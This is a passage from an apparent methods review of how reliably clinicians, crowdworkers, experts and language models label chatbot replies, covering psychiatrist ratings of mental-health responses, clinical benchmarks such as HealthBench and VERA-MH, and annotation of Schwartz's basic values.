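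Readers' reactions can also diverge from professional practice. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 participants rated supportive replies to people who had experienced verbal harassment. Emotional validation scores averaged 5.25 for replies by models, 4.38 for those by people without expertise, and 4.07 for those by human experts. The ratings don't show whether the experts held back validation for good reasons or simply wrote colder replies. A coder could at least identify what the experts did instead of validating.

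Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues report in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that recipients feel less heard when they believe a reply comes from AI than when they attribute a comparable one to a person. A coder should give both replies the same label. Chi's lay raters and Wang's participants did not know they were reading a model's words, so they may have rated the replies higher than people who know they are using a chatbot would.

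Neither kind of rating shows whether a reply helps the user. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, measured effects more directly by giving 13 people three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. Participants had trouble telling which versions were more empathic, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathic versions were associated with larger average increases in daily steps and a faster rise in the intention to follow advice. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that empathy helped, but it shows that the version people rate highest may not be the one that helps them most.

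## Psychiatrists who rated the same responses and disagreed

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate the same 360 chatbot replies. Their agreement was poor on all eight scales, even though psychiatrists assess suicide risk as part of their work, which should help them judge whether a reply to a suicidal user is safe. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging expert ratings does not produce a sound reference label and that hiring more experts would not help, though their data support the first claim better than the second.

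### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 messages that a user in distress might send, nine for each of ten risks. The risks included replies that support suicidal thoughts, collude with a delusion, or punish behaviour typical of ADHD. Each set of nine combined three levels of severity with three levels of openness. In the least open version of one message, a user with a drinking problem mentions only an after-work routine that has become "more... elaborate". GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages.

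The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on two harm factors and six quality factors. One quality factor, boundaries, covers whether the reply makes clear what a language model cannot do and when the user needs a professional. The rating screen showed a written description of each point on each scale. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each reply. The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards.

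The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha, and each psychiatrist's average score. This ICC measures absolute agreement, so differences in strictness between psychiatrists count as error.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
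| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the upper limit of "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. The pooled ICC is 0.269, higher than the ICCs for six of the eight individual factors. Pooling probably raises the ICC because it counts differences between factors as differences between items. For example, all three psychiatrists gave their lowest average rating to boundaries, which raises the pooled ICC but doesn't help distinguish good responses from bad ones.

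The low values also have different causes. Most scores on the harm factors were near the top of the scale, which left little variation between replies for the raters to agree on. The ICC of 0.186 for severity may therefore partly reflect the fact that the four models rarely wrote anything dangerous. On boundaries, the psychiatrists did disagree widely, and the average scores of raters A and C differed by 1.69 points.

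### Which end of the harm scale is safe

The paper describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways. In the rubric, a severity score of 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means "No foreseeable harm". But in the results, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as more harm. They infer that rater C found the replies both the most dangerous and the least helpful, and present this as evidence of a unified clinical framework.

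The psychiatrists almost certainly used the rubric's version, since its descriptions were on their screens. If high scores meant harm, all three would have rated the typical reply close to the worst possible while also calling it largely correct. The overall averages also combine harm and quality scores as if a high number were always good.

Of the three raters, C found the replies least harmful under the rubric but was by far the strictest on boundaries and empathy. A rater can defensibly hold both views, because a reply can be harmless and still cold. But the researchers used the harm scores as evidence for a unified framework, and this combination removes that evidence. It also means no single correction for strictness would fit rater C on every factor.

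### Suicide, psychosis and ADHD

Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each topic by calculating how far the three psychiatrists' scores for a reply lay from their average. The mean distance was 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The researchers call this a high-stakes paradox because the psychiatrists agreed least where a mistake could be fatal.

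The difference in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), which is small on a five-point scale, and each topic had only 36 replies. The two topics are also near the top and at the bottom of a list of ten, and choosing such a pair after seeing the results will often produce a significant difference by chance. Severity had no consistent effect either, since disagreement was higher for low-severity messages (0.512) than for moderate ones (0.497).

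Of the ten replies that divided the psychiatrists most, seven concerned suicide or self-harm, although these topics made up only a fifth of the material. This finding is more useful to a developer than the averages, because one badly misjudged reply to a suicidal user matters more than a slightly wider spread of scores.

### Three clinical outlooks

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good reply. Rater A, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, began each rating by asking, "could this hurt someone?" Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they offered little else, which fits rater A's high scores. Rater B, who treats adults, wanted to know whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat. Rater C emphasised cultural context and a chatbot's lack of information about a user's isolation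 or access to care.

Jafari and colleagues think the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different, coherent clinical philosophies, not because they made errors. The ratings for boundaries support this most clearly. Rater C said that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 (92%). Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

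The rubric made this disagreement worse. A score of 2 described a reply with no disclaimer that also "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A score of 4 required a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that contains no disclaimer, diagnoses nothing and sends the user to a doctor fits neither description. Rater C apparently based the score on the missing disclaimer, and rater A on the referral. They do differ about a chatbot's obligations to its users, but they also had to express two judgements in one number.

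The evidence for stable outlooks on the other factors is weaker. Each outlook is attributed to only one psychiatrist, so we can't tell whether others who share it would give similar scores. The interviews took place after the ratings, and the researchers searched them for explanations of the numerical patterns. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so some of the disagreement may arise because the same person would score a reply differently a second time.

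The psychiatrists also used the scales differently. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for rater A and 0.05 for rater C. Rater B seems to have recorded a similar overall impression on both scales, whereas rater C rated them separately. Averaging their scores would mix an overall impression of the reply with a judgement about its disclaimers.

### What averaging can repair

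By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three raters raises the pooled reliability from 0.269 to 0.525, which matches the figure in the study. Reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists, though the number for individual factors ranges from eight for active listening to 32 for boundaries.

The average rating can be stable even if psychiatrists apply different standards. If half of the profession insisted on an explicit disclaimer and half considered a referral sufficient, a large panel's average would reliably fall between the two groups' scores.

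Averaging two psychiatrists' scores may misdescribe the reply. If rater A gives boundaries a 4 and rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3. Under the rubric, a 3 means that the reply includes a partial disclaimer but is still mildly over-directive, which is not how either psychiatrist rated it.

Differences in strictness are easier to handle. Suppose one rater scores four replies 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2, 2 and 3. Both score the fourth reply highest, but Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores is −0.47 because the gap between the raters is larger than the differences between the replies. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores (centring) raises alpha to 1.

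The psychiatrists ranked the replies slightly alike on boundaries, even though the alpha was −0.203. The ICC for boundaries was 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123), and the form Jafari and colleagues used is positive only if raters' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together. The negative alpha therefore comes from the large differences between the psychiatrists' averages. Jafari and colleagues instead read it as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A rough calculation from the published averages and score distributions suggests that centring would raise the ICC for boundaries to between 0.2 and 0.3, about the level of the better factors.

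Centring does not solve the problem with rater C, though. The 332 replies that rater C scored 2 still have identical scores after subtraction, so only the other two raters' scores can rank them. Scaling each rater's scores to an equal spread would be worse, because it would give very large weight to the 28 replies that rater C scored differently.

Centring also hides the gap between raters A and C, a disagreement a developer must settle to decide whether a chatbot's disclaimers are adequate.

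### Averages for comparing models

The same reasoning applies to panels that compare models. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a counselling forum. GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an online therapist had each answered every question. The same five professionals rated all four answers to a given question, so differences in strictness cancel out when the answers are compared. If each professional were as reliable as a psychiatrist in the pooled results above, the average of five ratings of a single answer would have a reliability of about 0.65. Averages over all 100 questions would be more stable.

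Llama 3.3 scored 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality and GPT-4 scored 3.28. But GPT-4 declined to help and recommended a professional in about a third of its answers, while the raters flagged 14% of Llama's answers for unauthorised medical advice, against 7% of GPT-4's. A panel of people who thought like rater C might reward GPT-4's caution and narrow the gap. Because a preference for one model's style does not cancel out, even a ranking can depend on the mix of outlooks in the panel.

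### Agreement in other clinical panels

Several studies of clinicians report much higher agreement than Jafari's, but the raters chose from different sets of options and the researchers used different coefficients. The table puts the results on common scales as far as possible. The chance-corrected value for HealthBench is calculated here from the published agreement and pass rates.

| Study | Options | Two raters chose the same | Corrected for chance |
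|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Five-point scale | 32% to 38% | 0.15 (alpha) |
| OpenAI's clinicians | Desirable or undesirable | 71% to 77% | Not reported |
| HealthBench | Criterion met or not met | About 78% | About 0.38 |
| VERA-MH | Four categories | 83% | 0.77 (alpha) |

The second row comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses about suicide, severe symptoms such as psychosis, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI calls the reliability of their ratings "fair" but does not report how many clinicians judged each response, how they prepared, or how often they chose "undesirable".

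Without that last figure, the percentages are hard to interpret. Agreement of 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if clinicians called half of the responses desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they called 80% desirable. In the 80% case, two clinicians whose underlying opinions had a correlation of 0.27 would still give the same label 73% of the time. OpenAI's clinicians may have agreed better than Jafari's psychiatrists, but the published figures are compatible with the same weak agreement.

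HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues identified only 610 of the conversations (12.2%) as relevant to mental health.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on whether a response met one of 34 shared criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The HealthBench paper reports physician agreement of 55% to 75%, whereas Borgohain and Mariathas find 70% to 81% across seven groups of criteria, so the two papers must measure agreement differently.

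Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. Corrected for chance, their 78% agreement is only about 0.38, and part of that reflects some criteria being easier to meet than others. The published variances imply that agreement on which responses meet a given criterion is a little under 0.3, close to the values for the better factors in Jafari's study. A simple yes/no question did not make the physicians much more reliable, with chance and the difficulty of the criteria accounted for.

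Disagreement has a different source in HealthBench, where physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance in labels. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% not explained by physician or criterion as noise in case-by-case judgement. This overstates the noise, because the 81.8% also includes real differences between responses that physicians agree about. Two physicians disagree 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the variance, still the largest share.

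### Why the VERA-MH clinicians agreed

The clear exception is VERA-MH, a safety benchmark for how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had models play users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. Two of the six were psychologists, and the others were counsellors or family therapists.

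The clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts, rather than simply choosing a number. Their answers determined whether the chatbot's behaviour on each of five dimensions was best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful or not relevant, based on the most serious item. They had trained and calibrated beforehand, and the researchers measured agreement and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

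One of the form's rules settles the question that divided raters A and C. A chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI, or to remind the user, is rated "suboptimal" on the AI boundaries dimension. Clinicians can apply that rule whether they consider such reminders essential or pointless. In the terms used earlier, the VERA-MH clinicians were coders, while Jafari's psychiatrists had a rubric but often had to answer as respondents.

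The form may not fully explain the agreement, because other conditions also favoured it. The clinicians read whole conversations of up to 20 turns, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists saw one message and one reply and had to imagine the rest. Rater B remarked, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The simulated users ranged from no risk to immediate risk, and the chatbots' behaviour ranged from best practice to potentially very harmful, which gave the clinicians clearer contrasts. The alpha also pools five dimensions, so differences between dimensions can raise it, as they do Jafari's pooled ICC.

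All six clinicians and the researchers worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and rules for managing risk may have inflated the agreement. Feedback between batches could also have taught the clinicians habits that aren't in the form, as Bernts and Hak found with other coders. A second panel from outside the company, using only the form, would show how much of the 0.77 agreement comes from the instructions.

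Even on this panel, when two clinicians chose different categories, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", in 63 of 1,350 comparisons. A single item can move a chatbot's rating from one end of the scale to the other, so a small difference in interpretation may produce opposite ratings. Bentley and colleagues consider this a possible threat to the ratings' validity.

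### Keep the disagreement or rewrite the questions

Jafari and colleagues want researchers to preserve disagreement as data. They recommend reporting reliability for each factor and averaging ratings only where reliability is adequate. For the other factors, experts would state their clinical outlook before rating, and researchers would publish the scores by outlook. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of longer calibration, because experts who talk until they agree may be conforming to the group. They also see averaging as a policy choice, since it determines which errors a system will make and who suffers from them.

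The last point is persuasive, particularly for rare dangers. If one psychiatrist sees a serious risk in a reply and two do not, the average score makes the reply look acceptable, while a rule based on the most worried rater's score would send it for review. That rule can also do harm, because cautious replies can drive away users who have no other support. Choosing between the two errors requires a judgment about users' interests that can't be derived from a reliability coefficient.

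Sorting scores by outlook is less well supported, because nobody has shown that a psychiatrist's stated outlook predicts the scores. Researchers could test this by recruiting about ten psychiatrists for each outlook and checking whether those who share an outlook agree more with each other than with the rest. If they did not, the labels "safety-first" and "engagement-centred" would describe little more than how three people explained themselves.

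Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating disagreement as a warning that prompts human review or more cautious behaviour. This works when several people have already rated a reply, but a chatbot would need to recognise contested cases before anyone has rated them. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement in HealthBench from features such as the length and wording of the text. Their best model scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and one based on the meaning of the full text did no better than guessing.

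The alternative is to rewrite the questions until experts agree. Apart from VERA-MH, the main support for this comes from HealthBench. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for conversations that physicians had marked as lacking context or ambiguously worded as for conversations without such uncertainty. The odds did not rise when the medical question itself was unsettled. Supplying the missing information should therefore reduce disagreement, but most of it would probably remain, because this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance.

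Rewriting a rubric can also hide disagreement. The VERA-MH clinicians could agree about AI reminders because the people who wrote the rubric had already decided how serious it was to omit them. A dispute like the one between raters A and C would then take place among the rubric's writers, and users of the benchmark may never notice it. Bentley and colleagues reduced this risk by publishing the rubric and inviting comments from outside clinicians, developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

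To study boundaries, a researcher could both code what a reply contains and ask whether it is acceptable. Coders can establish whether the reply says that it comes from an AI, recommends professional help, or offers a diagnosis. Raters A and C would probably give the same answers. The researcher would separately ask psychiatrists, and perhaps patients, whether a reply without a disclaimer is acceptable for this user, and would report the spread of answers without averaging it. A developer who then decided to leave out the disclaimer would know how many clinicians objected.

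## Labelling texts with Schwartz's basic values

Clinicians label whether a reply is safe or appropriate. Other researchers label the values a model's replies express, for example whether a chatbot's career advice favours ambition or caution. Many use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of values.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people across situations and that people rank differently. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, trace his ten original values to a 56-item questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries answered. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, with short definitions from Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*

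| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change |
| Achievement | Success through competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint under social norms | Conservation |
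| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ends of the list join to form a circle, so universalism is next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who wants control over others, for example, will find it hard to put everyone's welfare first. A 2012 refinement of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. It distinguishes personal from societal security, and splits universalism into concern for others, tolerance and care for nature.

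The evidence for Schwartz's circle of values comes mainly from questionnaires about people's own priorities. Annotators instead label how far a text expresses a value, so their labels need not follow the same circle.

### Near misses and opposites

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to skip the family's Easter lunch for a weekend away with friends. The model answers, "I'd go to the lunch. Your grandparents have kept it going for forty years, and your parents expect you to be there." One careful reader labels the reply tradition because its first reason is a family custom, while another labels it conformity because its second reason is what others expect. Both have understood the reply and differ only over which reason matters more. A third reader who chose stimulation because of the weekend away would have missed that the reply advises against the trip.

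Plain agreement counts both kinds of mismatch as equally wrong. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, instead place the ten values at equal intervals around a circle with a diameter of 1 and measure the straight line between two labels. For values k steps apart, the distance is

d = sin(18° × k)

Neighbours such as tradition and conformity are 0.31 apart, and opposites such as conformity and stimulation are 1 apart.

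The square of this distance can serve as the difference function in Krippendorff's alpha. Suppose two annotators give each of several thousand replies one value, all ten values are equally common, and the annotators disagree on 40% of the replies.

| When the annotators disagree, they choose | Alpha, all mismatches equal | Alpha, squared distance on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring values | 0.56 | 0.92 |
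| Any two different values at random | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Opposite values | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The weighted alpha therefore measures whether annotators understand a text in roughly the same way. But annotators who disagree on 40% of replies cannot reliably tell a researcher whether a chatbot appeals to custom or to social pressure, so 0.92 overstates their agreement for that purpose. A study of that question should report both versions of alpha.

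### Labels from the crowd

*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel et al., 2022) presents an early crowdsourced dataset. Crowdworkers read short justifications of policy positions and chose from 54 concrete statements based on survey items, instead of the abstract names of the values. For example, "Have life accepted as is" stood for humility, one of the refined values. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann et al., 2026) describes this dataset and criticizes it mainly for its narrow material, because arguments are only a small part of political communication.

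Epstein and colleagues collected a much larger and more varied set of labels. In May 2024, 281 people installed a browser extension that copied posts from their X feeds. The researchers selected 5,211 of these posts, and 1,079 people recruited through Prolific rated 30 each, giving 32,370 annotations and a median of six raters per post. Each annotation covers all 19 refined values on a scale from 0 to 6. To save time, raters began with broad groups of values and rated the narrower values only within groups they had marked as present.

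Raters first completed a short training and then a test of four clear-cut posts. They needed only two correct answers to continue, so the test was lenient. Someone guessing yes or no at random for each answer would have had a 69% chance of passing.

For each post, the researchers compared two people's ratings of the 19 values by rank correlation, which is 1 if both people put the values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows how well, on average, different sources matched one person's ratings.

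| Source compared with one person | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-consensus posts | 0.294 |
| Personalised classifier | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 0.201 exaggerates the disagreement. If two people each see one value in a post and choose different ones, the correlation is about −0.06, whether the values are neighbours or opposites. If both see no values, the correlation is undefined and the pair drops out, even though the two agree perfectly. The researchers therefore want readers to compare the correlations only with each other.

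The researchers sampled posts that GPT-4o had scored at 4 or more for some value. Such a sample includes many of the posts that GPT-4o scores highly for a value people do not see in them, which may partly explain why it did worse than a randomly chosen person.

Epstein and colleagues think that people disagree because they understand the values differently. For example, raters agreed that the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" expresses concern for everyone's welfare but disagreed over whether it expresses humility. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. The researchers conclude that a single correct label would hide these differences, so they built a classifier that predicts how a particular person would label a post.

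The classifier needs 25 calibration answers from each person, about posts and values on which 51 people in an earlier study had disagreed. For each of the 19 values, it combines these answers with the labels from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. This raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. Random carelessness cannot be predicted from a person's earlier answers, so the gain suggests that some of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. The gain is small, however, and most of the disagreement remained unexplained. The researchers tested the classifier on new posts, but the same people could appear in both the training and test data, so it may do worse for someone new.

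Epstein and colleagues also rank the values by how far a rater's score lay from the average of the other raters. The average error was 1.62 points for humility and 0.41 for personal security, which they call one of the most agreed-upon values. Personal security's low error may just mean that few posts express it, since average error, unlike kappa, does not correct for rare labels.

A model can also look better than people when researchers compare both with an average. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a model's labels on 4,503 of the posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's typical error was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for individual people. But when raters disagree, a model can be closer to the average than any of them without matching anyone's opinion. A low error therefore shows that a model predicts averages well, which is useful for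 ranking posts for a whole population, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict how any one reader sees them.

### Labels from values researchers

Scharfbillig and colleagues tried to get annotators to interpret texts the same way. Their dataset covers 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos in nine languages, a total of 74,231 sentences. The 66 annotators had research experience with values and came from fields such as social psychology, political science and economics. They marked each passage that expressed a value, assigned it one of the 19 refined values, and recorded whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained. For example, a politician who warns about crime presents security as constrained.

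To train, annotators studied a guide to the theory, practised on flashcards with example sentences at four levels of difficulty, and then all labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. During the year of annotation, the leaders of the language groups met weekly to settle difficult cases and added their decisions to the guide. If a passage suggested several values, annotators were to choose the one it expressed most directly. This rule would not settle how to label the Easter reply, because both of its reasons are explicit.

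Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486 for the 19 refined values and 0.546 when the researchers merged the labels into the ten basic values. Both figures are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. The researchers calculated alpha only for passages that two annotators had both marked, with at least half of the words in common, so it measures agreement on which value a passage expressed but not on whether it expressed one at all.

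Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement to the interpretive nature of the task, but the differences between languages suggest that this is only part of the explanation. All the annotators used the same guide, yet alpha for the ten values was 0.70 among the Greek annotators, 0.69 among the French, 0.41 among the Dutch and 0.37 among the German. The Greek and German texts may have differed in difficulty, or the Greek team may have developed shared habits that the guide doesn't mention. Alpha stayed fairly stable within each language throughout the project, so the weekly decisions did not noticeably increase agreement, though they may have made the labels more consistent with the theory.

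After annotation, 21 curators with particular expertise in values settled the disputes. If two annotators had marked the same passage in the same way, the label stood. Otherwise, a curator used the guide and earlier decisions to choose a label, change the boundaries of the passage or remove the annotation. A further check compared similar passages across languages. The published labels are probably more consistent than the alphas suggest, but the alphas were calculated before curation, so they can't show how much more consistent, or whether two curators would settle the same dispute in the same way. Only one person annotated 12% of the texts, so there was no second opinion to reveal doubtful labels in them.

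The dataset can also be used to test whether labels of texts follow Schwartz's circle. Some neighbours, such as hedonism and stimulation, tended to appear in the same sentence, and some opposites, such as conformity and stimulation, seldom did. Tradition and hedonism are also opposites, yet they appeared together 2.41 times as often as expected by chance. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute this to mentions of festivals and national celebrations. Similarly, if the chatbot had added that the Easter lunch is always great fun, hedonism would also have been a sensible label for its reply.

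The same limit of the circle appears in a passage that argues for getting more qualified bus drivers on the road so that children reach school safely. One annotator labelled it universalism, as concern for others, and another labelled it security. These values are four steps apart, at a distance of 0.95, but both labels are reasonable. Distance on the circle is a good rough guide to how serious a disagreement is, but researchers still need to read a sample of the disagreements with large distances.

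As evidence of validity, Scharfbillig and colleagues compared the manifestos of different kinds of parties. Conservative parties had the strongest association with tradition, ecological parties emphasised nature, and liberal parties scored highest on self-direction. Political scientists would expect this pattern, but annotators who recognised a party from its manifesto may have expected it too, which would make it weaker evidence.

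### Labels from models

Milkova and Rudnev compared crowdworkers, experts and models on public posts from VKontakte, the largest Russian social network. The first task was to decide whether a post expressed any value. The majority label of three experts served as the reference.

| Annotators | Fleiss' kappa within the group | Share of positive labels that were correct | Share of positive posts found | F1 |
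|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.53 | reference | reference | reference |
| Three crowdworkers | 0.44 | 64% | 65% | 0.65 |
| Three runs of ChatGPT | 0.95 | 56% | 76% | 0.65 |

Crowdworkers and ChatGPT had the same F1 score but made different errors. The crowdworkers missed values in posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoyment of life, while ChatGPT wrongly found values in advertisements and stock inspirational phrases. Because of this difference, Milkova and Rudnev kept ChatGPT's labels unless all the crowdworkers agreed that a post expressed no value. The kappa of 0.95 measures only ChatGPT's consistency with itself.

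Milkova and Rudnev used GPT-4 and two panels of three experts to label posts for the ten values. The first panel judged one value at a time, with 200 posts for each value, and its average kappa was 0.30. The second panel could assign several values to each of 1,000 posts. Its overall kappa was 0.60, but the average across the ten values was 0.49. The second task may have been easier because experts who see the whole list can compare a value with its neighbours. But the two panels had different members and read different posts, so the task format may not be the only cause.

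Experts on both panels agreed least about conformity, with kappas of 0.09 and 0.27. On the first panel's posts, the majority vote of five GPT-4 runs identified 89% of the cases that most experts had marked, but only 44% of its positive labels matched the experts'. Because the experts were so inconsistent, some of the apparent false positives may have been defensible.

The average distance on the circle between GPT-4 and the second panel was 0.40, which Milkova and Rudnev describe as slightly more than the distance between neighbours. The agreement is weaker than this suggests, because two annotators who each picked one value at random would be 0.63 apart on average. The measure also averages the positions of all the values an annotator assigns to a post, so two annotators can be at distance zero with no label in common. This happens if one chooses tradition and hedonism and the other chooses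 power and universalism, because both pairs average to the centre of the circle.

#### Errors that lean one way

GPT-4 tended to err towards openness to change. It chose this group in 103 of the 1,051 cases (10%) where most experts had identified one of the other three wider groups. It made the reverse error in only 14 of the 335 cases (4%) where most experts had identified openness to change. Experts read posts about wanting to be healthy as a concern with security, whereas GPT-4 seemed to read them as being about fitness and self-improvement. GPT-4 also tended to see personal growth in posts by people who were exhausted or struggling to cope. The experts' reading is more convincing for these posts than for those about health, since "I follow a healthy lifestyle" may express either security or openness to change.

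Chetvergov and colleagues studied such errors in 20 newer models. They used 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, and asked each model which value each text expressed most clearly. The models chose the reference label in 68% of cases, and Gemma-4-26B did best with 86%. Of the wrong answers, 50.9% were neighbours of the reference label, about twice the 24.4% expected by chance, and 6.4% were opposites, compared with 10.8% expected by chance. This is good evidence that, at least for models, confusion between values largely depends on how close they are on Schwartz's circle.

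Many of the errors went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. In other words, they sometimes mistook a demand for fair treatment of everyone for a story about kindness to someone in particular. One-sided errors between neighbouring values do not cancel out in a large sample. Overall, the models' labels overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. A lenient measure of agreement would treat most of these mistakes as minor, yet they could change a study's conclusion about which values a chatbot expresses most.

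The reference labels in this study came from two other models, and the researchers used only texts on which both models agreed. Twelve people then checked the labels, two for each text, with a guide to the theory. They chose the reference label in 78.1% of cases, and the two people checking a text agreed in 62.4% (kappa 0.58). Both chose the reference label for 611 texts and at least one did for 950, which is almost exactly what one would expect if each person independently missed about a fifth of the labels. Both people agreed on a different value in only about 13 texts. The reference labels therefore seem sound, but this selection favoured clear texts, and ordinary replies would contain many more doubtful cases.

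The 20 models also had a harder task than the people, because their prompt listed the values without defining them. "Benevolence" can mean kindness to anybody in everyday English, so a definition might have prevented many of the errors with universalism.

#### Three values for a two-hour interview

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six analysts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, each identified the most prominent values, and a majority vote determined the top three. The analysts' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.389. Four open models then named the top three values under eight combinations of prompts and ways of dividing the text.

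The F1 score here is the share of the three values that match. Individual experts scored 58.2% against the majority of the other experts, or about 1.75 values out of three. The best model, Qwen3-30B, scored 56.6%, or about 1.70 values, while three values chosen at random would score 30%. The comparison slightly favours the model because its reference drew on all six experts. Experts did clearly better than the model when the order of the values also counted. With only 12 interviews, the scores are too uncertain to show that Qwen and the experts were equally good.

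Combining three models by majority vote improved the F1 score by 9.5 points over the average single model. That average includes a small DeepSeek model that scored 24.9%, which is worse than guessing. The combinations averaged about 55.5%, slightly below Qwen alone, so voting mainly reduced the effect of the weakest model.

All four models assigned security much more often than the experts did. In long conversations about money and family worries, a model may label any mention of risk as security, whereas an analyst asks what the person wants the money for. In both sets of Russian texts, however, models had too rarely assigned conservation, the group of values that includes security. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the texts and the task, so no single correction will suit every study.

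Kostina and colleagues also tested whether the models' labels varied most for the values the experts disagreed on. The correlation between variation across prompts and expert disagreement was 0.46 for Qwen and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the other models, so varying the prompt is a weak way to find the values people disagree on. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025), which also covers moral foundations such as care and fairness, models trained to reflect the spread of human labels did better. Like people's labels, theirs varied more with a text's complexity and polarity.

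#### Correcting the prompt

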